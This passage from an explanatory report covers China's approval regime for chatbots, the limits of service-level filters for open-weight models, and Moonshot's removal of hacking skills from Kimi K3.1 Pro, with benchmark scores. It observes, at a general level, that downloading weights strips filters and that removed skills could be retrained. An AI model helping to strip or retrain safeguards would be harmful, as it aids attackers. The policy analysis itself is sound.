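The effect after that is harder to find. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to simplify filing and reduce its cost to companies, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with the number of applications. The Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which only about 45% had been filed. Universities and research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public, so the unfiled models were not necessarily waiting for approval. Companies could also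 update a model more easily than launch one. Under the standard, they should reassess a model in-house after an important update, but the standard does not itself require another government test.

The approval rules do not explain why Chinese models trailed American ones. The models that Epoch AI used to measure the gap in those years had open weights, and developers could publish weights without waiting for clearance to run a public service. 01.AI, for example, released Yi-34B in November 2023, two months before its models appeared in the third approved group. Leading Chinese developers also narrowed the gap from 14 months to about four during 2024, while the filing rules were in force. A new company without a filed model, however, may well have lost months waiting for approval.

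### Whether it made models safer

The argument for the Chinese system is that someone other than the developer tested the product before release and could block it. No US developer faced such a requirement in 2023 or 2024. A company preparing for the inspection had to test for discrimination, privacy violations and bad medical advice as well as politics, which plausibly improved some chatbots. Nobody has published a comparison of the same models before and after the process, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Where the inspection made a chatbot refuse to name China's president, it protected the government and made the product worse for users.

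There is little reason to rely on the approvals as a check on dangerous abilities. The required tests did not cover them, and all the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed expected officials to focus on content. The omission probably did developers little harm in 2023, when the models were too weak to help a serious attacker much, but it mattered more by 2026.

### Weights that anyone can keep

Both the inspections and the filters apply to a service. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever the developer trained into the model, but not the keyword lists, output filters or staff who monitor conversations. A chatbot that depends on filters, as SenseChat seemed to, would lose most of its restrictions when downloaded. The 2025 standard requires companies that put models on phones to issue security patches, but they cannot patch or withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded.

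The rules place some limits on what companies in China can build from open weights. The 2024 standard requires a public service based on another company's model to use one that is on file with the regulator. Under this rule, a programmer in Shenzhen could experiment with Llama 2 but could not base a public chatbot on it unless Meta's model had been filed. The requirement favours Chinese open models within China, but it does not restrict people abroad or anyone who runs a model privately.

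Developers can best limit an open model before they release it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. The company said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

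Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement. A model that gets much better at programming evidently gets better at hacking even when its developer tries to prevent it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could also try to train the missing skills back in.

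According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro scored below a model people could already download. This meets Moonshot's stated aim, but it also means the aim depends on what its rivals release. Each time a less careful developer releases a stronger open model, Moonshot can release one almost as strong without advancing the frontier.

Neither safety standard required Moonshot to do any of this. In mid-October, about a week before the release, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then, so the proposal is unlikely to be the reason, though the company may have known it was coming. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations inspect and repair their own software, including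 old systems that get little attention. That benefit is real but depends on defenders repairing their systems before attackers use the same model to find the flaws.
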